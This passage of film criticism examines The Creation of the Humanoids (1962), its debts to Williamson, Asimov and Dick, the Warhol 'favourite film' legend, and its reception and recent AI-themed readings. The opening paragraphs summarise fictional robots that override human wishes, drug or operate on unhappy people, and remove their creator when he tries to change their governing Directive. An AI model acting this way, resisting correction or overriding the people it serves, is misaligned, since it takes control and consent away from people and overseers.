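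The humanoids apply the Directive without limit. They take over every business, stop people from driving and install doors that only humanoids can open. They give unhappy people drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. A man who came to shoot Sledge lies in bed after an operation, grinning and whispering that he likes the humanoids. When Sledge tries to change the Directive, they remove him from the planet, because he built them to protect the Directive from human meddling.

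Both sets of robots put human welfare above human wishes, but they harm people in different ways. Williamson's humanoids keep everyone alive in their own bodies and leave them nothing to do. Simms's robots replace the body and let the replica carry on with the dead person's work, love affairs and politics, even when the politics are hostile to robots. Cragis's complaint that robots are spoiling people into atrophy fits Williamson's world much better than his own.

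Williamson and Simms also invite different reactions to a character who comes to accept the machines. In *The Humanoids*, the hero approves of the machines after they have altered his mind. Williamson later said he had intended this as a tragedy, although reviewers disagreed about what it meant. In the film, Cragis's acceptance comes with a promise of children and a joke to the camera. Simms may have meant this as a happy ending, but a reader of Williamson would have reason to be suspicious of it.

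Critics disagree about how much Simms took from Williamson. Cairns says the film was adapted from a Williamson novel. B&S About Movies rejects that but says the script "brazenly borrows" from *The Humanoids*, without saying what it borrowed. The film and the novel both have hairless, metallic-eyed robots called humanoids that help to rebuild after a devastating war, a central machine brain, and a supreme rule with "prime" in its name. In the novel, a president's trusted aide also turns out to be a humanoid in disguise, rather like the replicas that the film's robots want in key positions.

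Simms could have found much of this elsewhere. Chatten, reviewing the film for Filmuforia, thinks Simms knew science fiction well and that the film is unusually faithful to the magazine stories of the 1950s. Classics of Science Fiction at first suspected that the film borrowed from Isaac Asimov and Philip K. Dick as well as Williamson. In Dick's story "Impostor" (1953), a man who is certain he is human discovers that he is a robot. This is closer to Cragis's story than anything in "With Folded Hands".

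Cyberpunk Review traces the prime law to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being and require it to obey orders. A reader correctly objected in the comments that none of the three laws requires robots to serve human interests. But the Committee reasons much like the computers in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which extend the rule against harming a human being to humanity as a whole and secretly manage the world economy for people's own good.

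Simms had probably read Williamson, since the name, the rule and the robots' appearance are too many similarities to be a likely coincidence. But the transplant, rapport, the Order and the love story have no counterpart in "With Folded Hands", and the film uses none of its characters or scenes. Crediting Simms with an original story is generous, but it is wrong to call the film an adaptation.

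## How the film was received, from 1962 to the present

Hardly anyone wrote about the film's arguments when it came out. According to TCM, it opened in Los Angeles on 3 July 1962 through a small distributor, Emerson Film Enterprises. An advertising flyer shows that at least one audience had already seen it in 1961. No mainstream review from that time has turned up, and Hoberman notes that the New York Times did not review it.

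The distributor promoted the film with short television advertisements, and Jack Pierce reportedly gave interviews and made up a Los Angeles television host as a humanoid during a live broadcast. The film then played drive-ins, suburban cinemas and children's matinees, apparently for several years and at the bottom of double bills.

The only known box-office figure is a forecast from 1962. The trade paper *Variety* expected the film and its companion, *Invasion of the Animal People*, to take a "sock" (very good) $10,000 in a week at a cinema called the Fox. The forecast covers two films at one cinema, so it can't show whether Barry's film made a profit.

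In November 1964 a Los Angeles television channel showed the film repeatedly as its "Million Dollar Movie" of the week. Erickson saw it when it first reached television, and remembers that the humanoids' eyes frightened him and the ending took him completely by surprise. When he watched it again for his DVD review, he noticed that the script gives the twist away much sooner, and concluded that he had missed this the first time.

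### Warhol as a robot

The film owes its fame to an art review. In *Andy Warhol's Silk-Screened Flowers*, published in the Village Voice of 3 December, Bourdon (1964) reviewed Warhol's new paintings and spent the first paragraph on the plot of *The Creation of the Humanoids*. He then asked why Warhol shouldn't identify with an R-96 robot, since Warhol had "a lot of cybernetic circuitry" behind his genial face.

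Warhol had made all the flower paintings from a single magazine photograph, which he enlarged into silk screens, stencils that can print the same image repeatedly. Bourdon reports that Warhol had made as many as 80 paintings in a day, and imagines him longing for an automatic process to replace his two assistants. At the opening, Warhol sat in a corner while one assistant, the poet Gerard Malanga, stood at the door accepting congratulations "like a turned-on R-70 humanoid". Bourdon adds, half seriously, that the paintings could turn the public into machines too, by showing people "mechanical ways of seeing and feeling". He ends by calling Warhol a genius.

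Warhol had told an interviewer in 1963 that he wanted to be a machine, which supports comparing him to an R-96. The comparison is less apt in one respect, because an R-96 replica keeps the dead person's feelings. The cool, efficient Warhol described in the review is more like Acto. Hoberman makes that comparison when he calls the clickers smug enough to belong at the Factory, Warhol's studio.

The story that this was Warhol's favourite film also apparently began with Bourdon's first paragraph. Hoberman quotes Bourdon as describing a film that Warhol "calls the best movie he has ever seen", but the Voice's own web transcription has "ever made". If Bourdon did write "made", he was passing on a joke in which Warhol claimed another man's film as his own, which would be in character for an artist who copied soup cans. But the transcription also calls Malanga "Gerard Miranda" just after naming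 him correctly, so "made" is probably another slip. Chatten's Filmuforia review also quotes "ever seen", though he may have taken it from a later writer. A copy of the printed newspaper would show which word appeared there.

Even "ever seen" is weak evidence, since it comes from one remark in a playful review, and Bourdon doesn't say when Warhol made it or whether he meant it. Later writers left out this uncertainty. In 2003 the reviewer Dave Sindelar stated as fact that the film was Warhol's favourite movie, while admitting that he couldn't know what Warhol had been thinking. REBEAT's *Fantasia Obscura* puts the claim in its headline, and the Film Fanatic review *Creation of the Humanoids, The (1962)* suggests that the film may be best known for it.

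In a 2004 essay on the film, Chris Fujiwara could not find a source for the remark attributed to Warhol, but thought that what it implied about the film mattered more than whether Warhol had said it. Your Film Professor's *Remakes/Reboots/Sequels That Need to Happen* asks readers for proof.

Far Out's *Andy Warhol's favourite movies of 1964* may offer better evidence. It prints a list of eleven films that Warhol supposedly gave the Voice, with *The Creation of the Humanoids* first, ahead of the Ann-Margret crime drama *Kitten with a Whip* and three James Bond films. A list from Warhol himself would confirm Bourdon's remark, but Far Out doesn't say which issue of the Voice it appeared in, or when. Warhol probably did like the film, or at least liked telling people so, but whether he preferred it to every other film is unproven.

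### Camp and the *Fleshapoids*

In March 1965 the New York Times Magazine published an article explaining the term "camp". The blog Center of Gravitas (2007) quotes the article's definition of camp as "a third stream of taste, entirely apart from good taste or bad taste". The article's examples included Tiffany lamps and Batman comics. According to Hoberman, the only known source for this detail, the magazine also listed *The Creation of the Humanoids* as "Pure Camp", along with feather boas and *Sleep*, Warhol's long film of a man sleeping.

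The critic Susan Sontag had used the same phrase a few months earlier in "Notes on 'Camp'", where she described the essential element of pure camp as "a seriousness that fails". Barry's film only partly fits this description, because its staging is solemn and often fails, but some of its comedy is deliberate. Hoberman enjoys the threat "I'll have your memory pulled so fast you'll never forget it", which Simms can hardly have written by accident.

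Mike Kuchar, a 22-year-old photo retoucher from the Bronx, was already planning his own film about robots that winter. Hoberman describes *Sins of the Fleshapoids* (1965) as Kuchar's version of "Warhol's favorite movie". Kuchar's film is set a million years in the future, after a nuclear war, when lazy humans live off robot slaves called fleshapoids. Two robots fall in love and have sex by exchanging electric charges, which Kuchar represented by scratching the film. At the end, the female robot gives birth to a toy robot.

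Kuchar shot *Sins of the Fleshapoids* on weeknights in friends' apartments, without a script, and told the story through narration, music and a few speech balloons, so it looks and sounds nothing like Barry's film, in which people stand still and talk. But the plots are very similar. In both films, robots serve the survivors of a nuclear war, fall in love and learn to reproduce. Hoberman cites no statement from Kuchar that he had Barry's film in mind, though the plot and the timing make it likely. Kuchar's film is the best evidence that Barry's influenced another film.

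### Sontag and Smithson

Sontag mentions the film in "The Imagination of Disaster" (*Commentary*, October 1965; reprinted in Rose's *Science Fiction*), in a passage about films in which aliens take people over. The victim is dead without knowing it and becomes efficient, obedient and content. Sontag observes that this can happen to anyone except the hero. She knows of one real exception, *The Day That Mars Invaded Earth* (1963), and describes *The Creation of the Humanoids* as "another variant but upbeat switch on the rule".

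In her two-sentence account, the hero discovers that he is a metal robot with almost indestructible insides, though he had noticed no difference in himself. He then learns that he will soon become a "humanoid" with all the properties of a real man. She dates the film to 1964, perhaps because of the television showings, and gets the robots' ranks backwards, since Cragis is already a replica, a higher grade than humanoid. Hoberman correctly reports that she found dehumanisation perhaps the most fascinating theme in science fiction films, but her praise is for the theme, and she doesn't discuss this film further.

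The film fits Sontag's argument less well than she noticed. She maintains that science fiction films never criticise society, even by implication, yet this one has bigots in Confederate caps. She also thinks such films are about disaster and leave the intellectual work to novels, but Barry limits the disaster to the opening shots of nuclear explosions and devotes the rest of the film to debate. Unlike the other victims she describes, who become placid, Cragis can still get angry and hate.

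Her essay mentions the film only briefly, but the Australian critic Adrian Martin, writing in the film journal Synoptique, is struck that it includes even this strange film, which he saw as a child and has looked for in vain ever since. He misremembers the title as "Invasion of the Humanoids".

In June 1966 the artist Robert Smithson put the film first in a list of science fiction "landmarks", ahead of *The Thing* and *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. In *Entropy and the New Monuments*, Smithson (1966) was writing about sculptors such as Donald Judd and Sol LeWitt, whose blank boxes and grids made him think of a universe running out of energy. His only comment on Barry's film is the bracketed label "Andy Warhol's favorite movie", so the story about Warhol had taken its familiar form within two years of Bourdon's review.

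The rest of the essay suggests why the film appealed to Smithson. He admired emptiness, flat surfaces and lack of action, qualities that film critics usually hold against Barry. He also claimed that perceptive artists dismiss serious movies as "too heavy on 'values'". This makes the film an odd choice, because its characters argue about values almost constantly. Smithson evidently cared more about how the film looked than about what its characters said.

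### Home video and the missing nine minutes

Monterey Home Video released the film on cassette in 1985, and Something Weird Video sold it later. Both tapes showed the full camera frame, including strips at the top and bottom that a cinema would have masked off. The first licensed DVD came out in 2006, when Dark Sky Films paired the film with *War Between the Planets*, an Italian space adventure that Erickson considers almost negligible. He praises the disc's colour and the condition of the original negative, but says the sharp picture exposes every flaw, including credits that appear late and out of line.

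The DVD runs 84 minutes, but most reference books, and TCM, give 75. The slightly faster playback of European television wouldn't account for the difference, since it would shorten the film only to about 81 minutes. Distributors may have circulated a shorter version, or reference books may have copied a wrong figure from one another. Nobody seems to have described what a shorter version left out. Since the DVD appeared, some writers, including Chatten in 2026, have still given 75 minutes, while Sci-Fi Film Fiesta gives 84.

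### Ideas and execution

Leonard Maltin's film guide calls the film a "slow, stagy cheapie" and gives it a BOMB, its lowest rating. The *Aurum Film Encyclopedia* describes it as interesting but "badly let down by Simms' over-talkative script". Michael Weldon, in *The Psychotronic Encyclopedia of Film*, calls it an "incredible little film". Richard Scheib, Moria's reviewer, considers it a "highly underrated gem" that shows how science fiction should work through ideas rather than special effects.

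These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Maltin's three words criticise the pace, staging and budget, and Aurum criticises the amount of talk, but neither criticises the ideas. Many admirers accept the complaints. Erickson thinks the film might be too talky even for the stage and that none of the performances is more than adequate. He predicts that the average viewer may well find it ridiculous, but that "idea-hungry science fiction fans will love it". REBEAT similarly says that Barry had an interesting idea but fell far short of the best possible version of it.

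Critics disagree mainly about how much the film's bad execution matters, and some think it helps. Cairns, who describes the film as shuffling between "genius and ineptitude", observes that all the actors seem like robots, and that this works because most of them are playing robots. Hoberman finds the film's mechanical quality appropriate and "almost poignant". This defence works better for the humanoids than for the Order, whose members are supposed to be passionate, and it doesn't excuse Barry for leaving so much of the story to dialogue.

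Admirers tend to praise the film for having many ideas without asking whether its arguments are any good. Erickson is a partial exception, because he questions whether Raven's operation moves a mind or only copies it. The University of Sydney's reviewer, who defends the film as thoughtful, is indignant that it scored only 5.9 out of 10 on IMDb. That score came from just 660 voters, and Chatten thinks the number of people who have seen the film is still tiny, although Daily Kos' *Automatons Androids and Artificial Intelligence AI in Cinema* (2024) calls it a cult classic. Classics of Science Fiction points to a ninety-minute episode of the podcast The Projection Booth in which three film buffs admit that the film has won them over.

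### Resemblance and influence

Critics most often compare the film with *Blade Runner* (1982), Ridley Scott's film about a policeman who hunts artificial people. Cairns thinks Barry anticipated all of its most interesting ideas by twenty years. In both films, some artificial people have someone else's memories and don't know they are artificial. The man who pursues them is artificial himself in Barry's film and may be in Scott's.

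None of this shows that Scott or his writers had seen Barry's film. *Blade Runner* adapts a novel by Philip K. Dick, whose "Impostor" had appeared seven years before Barry began shooting. Erickson connects the two films through Dick's books, which is a simpler explanation than direct borrowing. Cairns compares Barry's film with Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), in which machines outlive humanity, but doesn't claim an influence either.

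Far Out makes the bolder claim that Andy Warhol made a robot of himself because he liked Barry's film so much, but offers no evidence. Warhol took part in a project to build the robot for a stage show in the early 1980s, with the producer Lewis Allen and the director Peter Sellars. He had wanted to be a machine since at least 1963, so he hardly needed the film to give him the idea, and the robot came nearly twenty years after Bourdon's review.

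More direct borrowings from the film are minor. The Australian band All India Radio used some of its dialogue in the song "MovieStar", and the American band Powerman 5000 reportedly sampled the line "You are a robot". In July 1995 Popular Mechanics took the film's title for a feature about Cog, a robot Rodney Brooks was building at MIT, which had a head, a torso and video cameras for eyes.

TechRadar's *Before The Matrix and The Terminator* revisits that feature and contrasts Brooks's and Simms's ideas about machine intelligence. The film's robots pool their knowledge in a central computer. Brooks thought a robot had to learn by moving about and sensing things for itself, so Cog had to discover how turning its head changed the view from its cameras.

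### Recent readings in the light of AI

Some recent writers treat the film as a forecast. A June 2025 post on Sci-Fi Film Fiesta calls it "deceptively intelligent" and says its ideas matter more now that people must come to terms with "smarter" technology. Far Out calls it "ominously poignant" for the same reason. Neither explains which of the film's ideas has come closer to reality.

TechRadar is more specific, saying that the father-mother has become a cloud AI service, which runs on distant servers shared by many devices, and that the thalamic transplant has become training data, the huge collection of human work from which an AI system learns. The first comparison is reasonable, since the humanoids also share what they learn through one machine. The second misses the purpose of the transplant. Raven moves one person's memory into one body so that the person can go on living, whereas training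 mixes the work of millions of people and isn't meant to preserve any of them.

TechRadar also suggests that the fear of replacement has shifted from bodies to mental work, as programs write, design and diagnose. This fear resembles Cragis's complaint about lost incentives, but the film's robots plan to keep human minds and replace only the bodies.

The article's headline wrongly credits the film with introducing the idea of centralised intelligence. Williamson's humanoids already had a central brain in the 1940s. Daily Kos makes a similar mistake in calling *The Creation of the Humanoids* the first film with androids that have synthetic skin and imitate people. *Metropolis* featured a robot double of its heroine in 1927.

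In his January 2026 review, Chatten finds electoral fraud topical and connects it with John F. Kennedy's disputed victory over Richard Nixon in 1960, the year the film was shot. He is presumably thinking of the selector, which chooses the leaders in the film. He doesn't mention AI, though the selector resembles present AI more closely than the transplant does, because nobody knows how the selector reaches its decisions.
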